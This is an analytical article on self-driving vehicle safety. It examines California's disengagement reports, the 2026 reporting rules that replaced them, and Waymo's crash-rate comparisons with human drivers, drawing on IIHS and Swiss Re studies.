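distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the software takes half a second to react. A taxi at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) that slows by 7 metres per second every second stops in about 15 metres. A loaded truck at 65 mph (29.1 metres per second) brakes less sharply. If it slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs about 120 metres, eight times as far. Most of the difference comes from speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The truck's weaker braking adds the rest, since a car braking as hard as the taxi would stop from 65 mph in about 75 metres. If a wet road halves the truck's braking, it needs about 225 metres.

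A truck's sensors have to identify a stalled car or a strip of tyre much further away than a taxi's do, when it is only a few dots in the lidar data. Aurora's new sensors reach up to a kilometre, which a truck covers in 34 seconds at 65 mph. A taxi in a city rarely has or needs such a long unobstructed view. Its problems are closer and more varied, such as a child between parked cars or a driver who waves it through a junction.

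Stopping safely is also harder for a truck. A taxi can usually pull up at the next kerb, but a truck may have only a narrow shoulder beside traffic moving at 70 mph, and its trailer makes it slow to change lanes. If a tyre bursts, Aurora has to send someone to help, possibly to a desert road hours from its nearest depot.

Some of the work carries over between trucks and taxis. Both need to recognize other cars and predict what they will do, and Aurora designed its system for both. Its trucks also drive some city streets between depots and the highway. But Waymo's experience suggests that the differences are large. Freeways have been one of its weaker areas even in cars. California barred it from them in November 2026, after years of successful driving on city streets. Waymo also developed heavy trucks until July 2023, when it shelved the program to concentrate on taxis.

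## What do California's disengagement reports show?

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report their disengagements. News outlets and campaigners have often ranked developers by their test miles per disengagement. For the year to November 2025, Zoox averaged about 60,700, Waymo about 19,200 and Nuro 646. This measure makes Zoox look three times as good as Waymo, which is very hard to believe given how much more driverless driving Waymo does.

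### What companies had to report

The reporting rule applied to every company with a DMV permit to test on public roads, with or without a safety driver. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology has detected a failure, or because safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, having to switch the system off to protect the passengers or the public also counts.

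Each company filed a report by January 1 covering the 12 months to the end of November. The report described what caused each disengagement, what kind of road it happened on, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. It also listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. Companies left out simulations, driving on private roads and driving under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

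The score is a simple division:

miles per disengagement = autonomous test miles ÷ disengagements

Most disengagements don't prevent a crash. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) explains that safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so they often do it unnecessarily. Waymo replays these moments in a simulator to find out what the car would have done. Sometimes it would have driven on normally, sometimes it would have drifted out of its lane with nobody nearby, and sometimes it would have hit something. The software also hands over control when one of its internal checks fails, often because of a glitch it could have handled.

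Disengagement rates are therefore not comparable to human crash rates. Robohub estimates that human drivers have a minor collision about every 100,000 miles. Waymo's test cars then averaged 11,000 miles between disengagements, but that doesn't mean they would have crashed nine times as often as people do.

### The latest scores

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That was twice the previous year's 4.5 million. Cars without a safety driver drove about 553,000 of those 4.5 million miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

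The company figures below are from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, which draws on the DMV's data. Consumer Watchdog is a campaign group that was opposing a ballot measure backed by Uber, Nuro's partner.

| Company | Year to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
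| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

The three companies' 2025 miles add up to only 4.7 million. Other companies must have driven the rest, unless the group's totals leave out some testing, such as driving without a safety driver.

Nuro drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, an average of 646 miles per disengagement. It drove 25% fewer miles than the year before but had more than twice as many disengagements, so its average fell by 68%. Consumer Watchdog misread the average when it concluded that Nuro's cars couldn't go 700 miles without a human stepping in. If the disengagements came at random, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have had none.

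Nuro's poor score also did not predict its progress. Within a year, its new robotaxi was driving on public roads without a safety driver.

Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so luck could have changed its score considerably. A reasonable range for its underlying rate is one disengagement every 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Even the low end of that range is twice Waymo's score, so luck can't explain the gap. Either Zoox's software was much better than the software Waymo was testing, or the companies differed in what they counted or where they drove.

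### How Cruise tied with Waymo

Waymo's score rose from about 5,600 miles to 11,000 in the 2018 reports. It drove 1.26 million test miles that year and had the best score of any company, according to Matthews (2019), in *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif*. Two years later, Cruise had almost caught up. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, gives these figures for the top three:

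| Company | Test miles, 2020 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| Cruise | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 |
| AutoX | 40,734 | 2 | 20,367 |

The ranking depended on very few disengagements. Cruise would have come first with two fewer, and AutoX, a Chinese developer, would have beaten both Waymo and Cruise with one fewer. Cruise pointed out that it had averaged more than 60,000 miles per disengagement in the second half of the year and had no reportable disengagements in the last three months.

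In October 2023, soon after Cruise got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, a human driver there hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

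The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It found the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the company had not made the dragging clear to officials. Cruise then halted driverless service nationwide. It isn't among the six companies that The Robot Report lists as still able to test without safety drivers when the 2023 reports came out. By the time General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, Cruise had admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

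Cruise's score in 2020 could hardly have predicted any of this. Safety drivers supervised nearly all the driving behind the score and would normally take over at the moment of a crash, so nobody would learn what the software would have done next. Crashes in which another driver throws a pedestrian under the car are also so rare that 770,000 test miles would probably not include one. And Cruise wrote its own reports, so a good score was no evidence that the company would be honest with regulators after a serious crash.

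### Companies decide what to count

The definition of a disengagement leaves companies a lot of room to decide what to count. Nissan didn't count disengagements that started or ended a test run, while the chipmaker Nvidia did, according to CleanTechnica's *Annual Autonomous Car Disengagement Report Shows Waymo & GM Leading The Pack* (2018). If two cars drive identically but one company also counts the end of every trip, that company will score lower.

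Apple's figures show how much the disengagement rate can depend on which disengagements are counted. In 2018, Apple reported about one disengagement every 1.1 miles, the worst rate of any company. From July that year, it also flagged "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Consumer Watchdog reports that Apple counted 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The two rates cover different periods, but software improvements could not plausibly explain a difference of about 1,800 times.

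The California DMV has described its disengagement reporting rule inconsistently. The rule's text covers failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

A company could also report fewer disengagements by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous, or by using more remote assistance. The car stays in autonomous mode while it gets remote help, so there is no disengagement to report.

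### Harder roads lower the score

A company that tests on quiet streets will usually have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city centre, even if its software is worse. Suppose two companies, Cedar and Maple, each drive 200,000 test miles. Maple's software goes twice as far between disengagements on both kinds of road, but Maple could still report more of them because it tests mostly downtown while Cedar tests mostly on quiet streets.

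| | Cedar | Maple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles per disengagement, quiet streets | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Miles per disengagement, downtown | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Miles driven on quiet streets | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Miles driven downtown | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Disengagements on quiet streets | 18 | 1 |
| Disengagements downtown | 20 | 90 |
| Published score | 200,000 ÷ 38 = 5,263 | 200,000 ÷ 91 = 2,198 |

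Cedar's score is more than twice as good as Maple's, even though Maple's software is the better choice on every street. The DMV's reports listed the type of road for each disengagement, but only in broad categories such as "street" or "freeway". They didn't break down the miles by road type, so outsiders couldn't calculate a separate score for each type.

### New software lowers it too

Developers test to find problems, so once a system drives well in one district, its engineers learn more by moving to a harder one or by installing a new version that still has many faults.

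Suppose a company's established software disengages every 50,000 miles and its next version every 5,000. If the company drives a million test miles and uses the new version for a tenth of them, it will have 38 disengagements, or one about every 26,300 miles. If it uses the new version for half of them, it will have 110, or one about every 9,100 miles. Neither version has got worse, and the company may well be improving faster because it is testing the new one more.

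Waymo made a similar objection in 2021, even though it had just come first. It said its tests covered different vehicles, software and environments, so the rate in any one year couldn't predict how its cars would perform in the real world. Its later record supports this. Its 2025 score of 19,234 was higher than in 2024 but 36% below its 2020 score. Over those five years, Waymo expanded from offering driverless rides to everyone in its Phoenix service area to running more than 3,000 cars in several cities.

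### Waymo's commercial fleet doesn't count

The reports exclude commercial driving, which is their most serious flaw for comparing Waymo with its rivals. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026. That is ten times the test mileage used to calculate its 2025 score, and they drove it in a quarter of the time.

The reports exclude driving done under a deployment permit, and Waymo's driving moves to that permit once its software is ready to carry paying passengers on a set of streets. This removes Waymo's best-tested driving, and what remains is more likely to involve new software, new areas and unusual tasks. Zoox had no deployment permit in California, so all its autonomous driving on the state's public roads counted as testing, including the driving it did best. This may explain much of Zoox's lead over Waymo, but nobody can work out how much from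 the published scores.

### Were the reports any use?

The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Crowe defended using them anyway, arguing that they were the best information available without a standard way to evaluate self-driving cars. That was a fair point in 2021, because the state required every company with a testing permit to file the same form, even after a bad year.

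Very large differences in disengagement rates probably reflected how far along companies were. In 2020, Toyota's cars disengaged every 2.4 miles and Mercedes's every 26, and neither company was close to running a driverless taxi service. But the rates were much less useful for predicting which of the more serious developers would succeed, as those companies' later history shows.

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2020 | What happened later |
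| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 29,945 | Runs the largest driverless taxi fleet in the US |
| Cruise | 28,520 | Lost its driverless permits in 2023; lost its funding in 2024 |
| Pony.ai | 10,738 | Had 2,768 robotaxis in September 2026 |
| Argo AI | 10,519 | Closed in 2022 |
| WeRide | 6,507 | Had more than 2,300 robotaxis in October 2026 |
| Nuro | 5,034 | Began driverless robotaxi tests on public roads in November 2026 |
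| Zoox | 1,627 | Gives the public driverless rides in two cities |
| Aurora | 330 | Leads in driverless trucks |

Nuro moved from supervised testing to driverless robotaxi tests while its miles per disengagement fell from 5,034 in 2020 to 646. Both its vehicles and the roads they drove on had changed, since Nuro was developing small delivery robots in 2020. Aurora drove only 12,208 test miles in California that year and did most of its work elsewhere, so its California score was a poor measure of the company as a whole.

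A company's trend over two or three years was probably more informative than its rank among developers, provided it kept the same definition of a disengagement and tested on similar roads. The written descriptions could also be useful, though some were vague. Waymo's 2018 report attributed some disengagements to failures to detect objects and others to reckless road users, while Apple's gave reasons such as "manual takeover".

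### Tesla's 562 miles

Tesla reported only 562 autonomous test miles in California from 2016 through 2025, and none since 2019, according to CBT News. Four prototypes drove 550 of those miles in 2016, mainly to make demonstration videos, according to Electrek's sources. Those cars disengaged about once every three miles, according to Robohub. Tesla's customers had by then driven roughly 300 million miles with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, but those miles did not belong in the reports.

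Tesla can't soon offer driverless rides in California because it has so few registered test miles. It holds only the most basic permit, which requires a safety driver, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Even if the DMV accepted miles from 2016, Tesla would have about 1% of the 50,000 it needs for the first testing phase.

Driving 50,000 miles shouldn't be an obstacle for Tesla, because its whole robotaxi fleet could cover that distance in just over five hours at its early December pace. Tesla lacks test miles because it chose to run a supervised Level 2 service in California.

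Customers use Tesla's FSD in California every day, and Tesla runs robotaxis without monitors in six cities elsewhere. Its lack of reported disengagements therefore doesn't show that its software barely drives in California or couldn't pass the tests, but it isn't evidence of a good record either. The nearest public substitute for disengagement reports is the data that FSD owners collect themselves, which has serious biases of its own.

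The 2026 rules could still bring Tesla into California's reporting system for self-driving cars. According to the California DMV, the rules define an autonomous vehicle partly by whether its maker designed it "with the goal of" driving at Level 3 or above. If the DMV decided that Tesla's supervised cars met that definition, Tesla would have to treat its driving in the state as testing and report it.

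### What replaced the reports

California abolished disengagement reports when its new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The DMV had concluded that disengagements were no longer the most meaningful measure of safety, because many happen for routine reasons. Developers had argued for the change. They had an interest in reporting less, but the Apple figures support their claim that routine disengagements far outnumber the important ones.

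Companies now file several separate reports, which California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists by type of permit:

| Report | What counts | Who files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failures | A malfunction prevents the software from driving reliably, and the person at the wheel takes over | Tests with a safety driver, monthly; Level 3 cars in public use, quarterly |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests, monthly; deployed Level 4 and 5 cars, quarterly |
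| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | All tests, monthly |
| Miles | Miles driven in autonomous mode | All tests, monthly; deployed cars, quarterly |
| Crashes | The same crashes as under the federal crash-reporting order | All permit holders, after each crash and monthly |

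Crash reporting began immediately, monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. If NHTSA withdraws its federal order, California will keep the June 2025 version of the crash-reporting requirements. Since July 1, police have also been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

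The biggest improvement is that commercial fleets now have to report. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard, and the old reports would have left them all out. Waymo and Zoox must also use the same definition of an immobilization, although Waymo has a commercial service and Zoox is still testing. Dividing each company's immobilizations by its driverless miles would give a much fairer comparison than the old scores, though the companies would still be driving on different roads.

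If remote assistance staff free a stuck car, the stop doesn't count as an immobilization. A company with more of these staff could therefore report fewer immobilizations without having better software.

Companies also have some discretion over what they report as a system failure. If a safety driver grabs the wheel because the car is about to turn across a cyclist's path, the driver may have prevented a serious crash. But the company could argue that every part of the system was working and the software made a bad decision. The new rule may not cover that case, although the old one clearly did.

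Hard braking is much less open to dispute because the car's instruments measure it. But it can be the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. The 35 mph threshold also excludes many of the city streets where robotaxis do most of their driving, including most of San Francisco's.

The new reports don't continue the old series, so nobody will be able to compare a company's 2027 figures with its score for 2025. The DMV's instructions set deadlines for companies to file the new data but give no date for publishing it.

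## Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

On city streets, Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Waymo reports 82% fewer through June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund, got 81% from an earlier, much smaller set of crashes. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how researchers estimate the human crash rate, and Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they prevent deaths.

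### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its crashes of one kind, divides by its driverless miles and compares the result with a human benchmark:

crash rate = crashes of one kind ÷ millions of miles driven

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ human benchmark)

The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file under the federal crash-reporting order. Waymo counts a crash no matter who was at fault, and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It leaves out crashes where nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police databases don't count those cars as crashed vehicles.

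The human benchmark comes from state police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It is a rate of crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Waymo's figures count its own cars' crashes and miles, so crashed vehicles per mile is the right comparison. Using crashes per mile for human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

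Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive, because its customers mostly travel in dense districts, where people crash more often. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If people do 30% of their driving downtown, the citywide rate is 3.2. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2. Waymo makes this adjustment using map squares of about half a square mile each. In data through July 2024, the adjustment raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, according to Waymo (2025).

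Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for injury crashes that are never reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't adjust its own count because it has to report any crash with an alleged injury, and its cars' sensors record what happened. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

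The benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the human crash rate and make it less comparable to Waymo's, which comes mostly from city driving. The results therefore don't apply to freeways.

### Results through June 2026

These figures cover all 271.3 million driverless miles on Waymo's safety page. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes Waymo says it avoided.

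| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers (0.67 versus 3.77). Its rate of airbag crashes is also 82% lower, which is reassuring because the airbag benchmark doesn't depend on the 32% adjustment.

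The serious-injury result is the most impressive, at 95% below the benchmark, but it is based on three crashes, two in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in Phoenix. Luck can't explain the difference between three crashes and the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. But with so few crashes the percentage is imprecise, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% below the benchmark. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" until it gets the report.

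Waymo says its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). That claim fits the serious-injury figures, where the human rate is about 19 times Waymo's. It also fits crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself, at 0.05 per million miles against 1.06 for human drivers. But it doesn't hold for injury crashes as a whole, where the human rate is only between five and six times Waymo's.

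Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes are collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 15 such collisions, compared with 404 expected. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Usually the other driver runs into the robotaxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies between 2021 and 2024, and found that the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

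The results by city vary mostly because human drivers do.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The Bay Area has 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected at the human rate, because the human benchmark there is very high. If the Bay Area is excluded in case that benchmark is wrong, the reduction in injury crashes across the other four areas is still 73%.

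The overall percentages have been very stable. Waymo reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the same three outcomes through March 2026. But these percentages are based on lifetime totals, so new problems change them slowly. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled between April and June, the published reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Checking whether the latest software is as safe as the last version would require analyzing the data on individual crashes, which Waymo lets anyone download.

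### The Insurance Institute's study

In July 2026 IIHS published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Like Waymo's comparison, it uses police-reported crashes for human drivers. To account for unreported crashes, Waymo estimates how many crashes people fail to report and adds them to the human total. *Rise of the machines* leaves the human total unchanged and instead removes the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary person wouldn't have reported.

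The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Many were duplicates, and the records described 977 separate incidents. The researchers dropped those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They then read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

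Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period and had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, again excluding freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Waymo had 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

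Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is a matter of judgement, and it removed most of the crashes. The paper checks these decisions against records of police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. The paper presents this as a sign that its method, if anything, counted too many crashes against the robotaxis. That seems too generous to the method, because the last group was by far the largest, with 577 crashes. Police were involved in about 180 crashes altogether, 13% more than the 159 the paper counted. If the same was true of Waymo's driverless crashes, its rate would be 64% below the human one instead of 68%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

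Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. If they crashed as often as people, they would have had about 203, and a count as low as 64 would almost never happen by chance. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the sample is far too small, since it compares a few dozen robotaxi crashes with millions of human ones, and 50 million miles with 222 billion. But the size of the human group hardly matters to this comparison.

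Jalopnik makes a better point about speed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was missing for about a quarter of the human crashes. This suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes injure fewer people. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, so it may also have driven more at night, when crash rates are higher. Nobody has the mileage data needed to adjust for either difference.

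### Why Austin and San Francisco looked worse

The Institute's results differed widely between cities:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
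| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had only just started there. Its cars had two crashes, neither of which injured anyone, and at the human rate they would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

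By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many. It had about 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 expected, and its airbag crash rate was 90% below the benchmark. The Institute used different measures, so these results don't directly correct its figure. But a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers in Austin would be very unlikely to have rates this low.

The San Francisco result is more interesting, because 25 crashes are enough to take seriously. Part of the explanation is that Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city, while the human figures cover an urban area that includes Oakland and other places across the bay. People probably crash less per mile in the quieter parts of that area.

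The police records are probably an even bigger problem. According to Waymo, police data in California systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. Waymo has an interest in saying so, but the Institute's own figures also suggest this. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in its San Francisco data and only 29% in Phoenix. Crashes in San Francisco are unlikely to cause injuries nearly twice as often, so many of the minor ones must be missing from the data. Some of the difference comes from Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting, which is $300 instead of California's $1,000. For injury crashes alone, which police record more reliably, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers, although that is based on only five crashes.

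### Two very different human benchmarks

Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the Institute estimates 81% fewer. But Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the Institute's is 1.49.

Waymo's two adjustments to its benchmark explain most of the difference. Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes lowers the benchmark from 3.77 to 2.56, and also removing the adjustment for where its cars drive lowers it to roughly 2.0. Much of the rest probably comes from the Institute's use of whole urban areas and from the different mix of cities and years.

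Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is 55% lower than the Institute's 1.49, even though the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to police, while the Institute's includes only reported crashes. The 81% and 82% figures are close partly by coincidence, given how much their methods and periods differ, but Waymo keeps an advantage under every reasonable benchmark here.

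### What insurance claims add

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Liability insurance pays the other side when the insured driver is responsible, so claims come closer to measuring the crashes a driver causes. They also avoid the gaps in police records.

The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims in those miles and 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had. The second study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

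The second study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars. The average human-driven car is several years old, while Waymo's are fairly new, so some of Waymo's advantage could come from better brakes and warning systems. Swiss Re therefore made a separate benchmark from cars of model years 2018 to 2021, many of which had automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than this benchmark, according to Waymo (2024). The newer human-driven cars had fewer claims than older ones, but the difference was small compared with Waymo's.

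Swiss Re did this work with Waymo, and the 25.3 million miles it covers are less than a tenth of what Waymo has driven since. Claims also depend on how people behave after a crash. Someone may be more willing to claim against an Alphabet subsidiary than against an individual driver, or less willing to exaggerate when the other car has recorded the crash. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

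### Waymo's part in the evidence

Most of the research on Waymo's safety comes from Waymo. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues wrote the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles and is the basis for the method on the company's safety page. Peer reviewers can check whether a method makes sense, but they don't normally look for crashes missing from the data.

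Waymo's best defense of its safety figures is that it publishes the data. Anyone can download its mileage, the benchmark figures and a list that matches each crash to its federal report. Outsiders have used these files, and in October 2024 Waymo thanked two people, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for comments that had led to some of the changes in its latest update. In that update, Waymo began to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its total. It also introduced the adjustment for where its cars drive, which raised the human benchmark and helped Waymo far more than the four crashes hurt it. The adjustment is reasonable, but it shows how much a technical choice can change the headline figure.

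Hiding an injury crash would be difficult and risky. The other people involved could go to the police, a lawyer or a newspaper, and NHTSA can act against a company that doesn't report. Cruise lost its permits partly because it wasn't open with regulators about one crash.

The Institute did its own analysis, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash accounts that Teoh and colleagues read. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies. There is some evidence that companies' accounts favour their own cars. Jang had an AI model read them and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognized only seven of them. The model may have misread some of the accounts. This is a reason for caution about claims that other drivers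 cause most of Waymo's crashes, but it matters less for the overall crash rates, which ignore fault.

### Drunk, tired and professional drivers

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver might reasonably ask whether a Waymo is safer than they are.

Waymo can't be compared precisely with sober, attentive drivers, because police records show only some of the crashes that involve drunk drivers, and there is no good count of the miles people drive drunk or sober. But even if impaired and distracted drivers accounted for half of all human injury crashes and drove no miles, which exaggerates their effect, the benchmark for everyone else would be about 1.89 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. Under the same mileage assumption, Waymo's advantage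 would vanish only if those drivers accounted for 82% of injury crashes. Even the most careful drivers get hit by other people, and the benchmark includes those crashes.

Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with either average drivers or professional ones. The average driver is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis make its streets safer, since they replace trips by all sorts of drivers. A professional driver would be a better benchmark for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi.

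Early research comparing robotaxis with ride-hailing drivers is of little help in judging Waymo's driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. It had only about a million miles of data on driverless Waymo cars. Self-driving companies also had to report even the slightest contact at the time, which an Uber driver might well not mention. Waymo says that no public data exist for a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. This gap is important because robotaxis most directly replace these drivers.

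Waymo has used simulation to compare its software with models of good human drivers. In one model, the driver is always sober and watching the danger. In June 2026 Waymo introduced another, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, in which the driver constantly imagines what might happen next and chooses the safest and most predictable course, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Such models can show whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash, but not how often human drivers crash in the real world, because real people aren't always so attentive.

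### Empty cars

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. Jang studied driverless cars from all companies and estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between robotaxis and human drivers in how often their crashes injure someone.

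Most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. Empty cars affect only how harmful a crash is once it happens. If the empty cars in the Institute's study had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Raising Waymo's current injury rate by the same proportion gives 0.93 per million miles, still 75% below the benchmark. Airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag result shows the same 82% reduction.

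Empty driving also adds traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider, so each passenger mile required about 1.9 miles of driving. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles driven, that comes to about 1.3 per million passenger miles. Someone who takes a Waymo instead of driving the same distance would therefore cut expected injury crashes by roughly two-thirds, rather than by 82%. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so Waymo's advantage over them would be larger.

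### Deaths

The most important question is whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it is also the hardest to answer because fatal crashes are so rare. In the Institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about one during the 50 million miles that the study covered. They were in none, but that difference is too small to show that they are safer.

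Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result. It had three crashes in the category of serious injury or worse, which includes deaths, so at most three were fatal, not counting any still waiting for a police report. Three instead of six would be encouraging, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do that well about 15% of the time.

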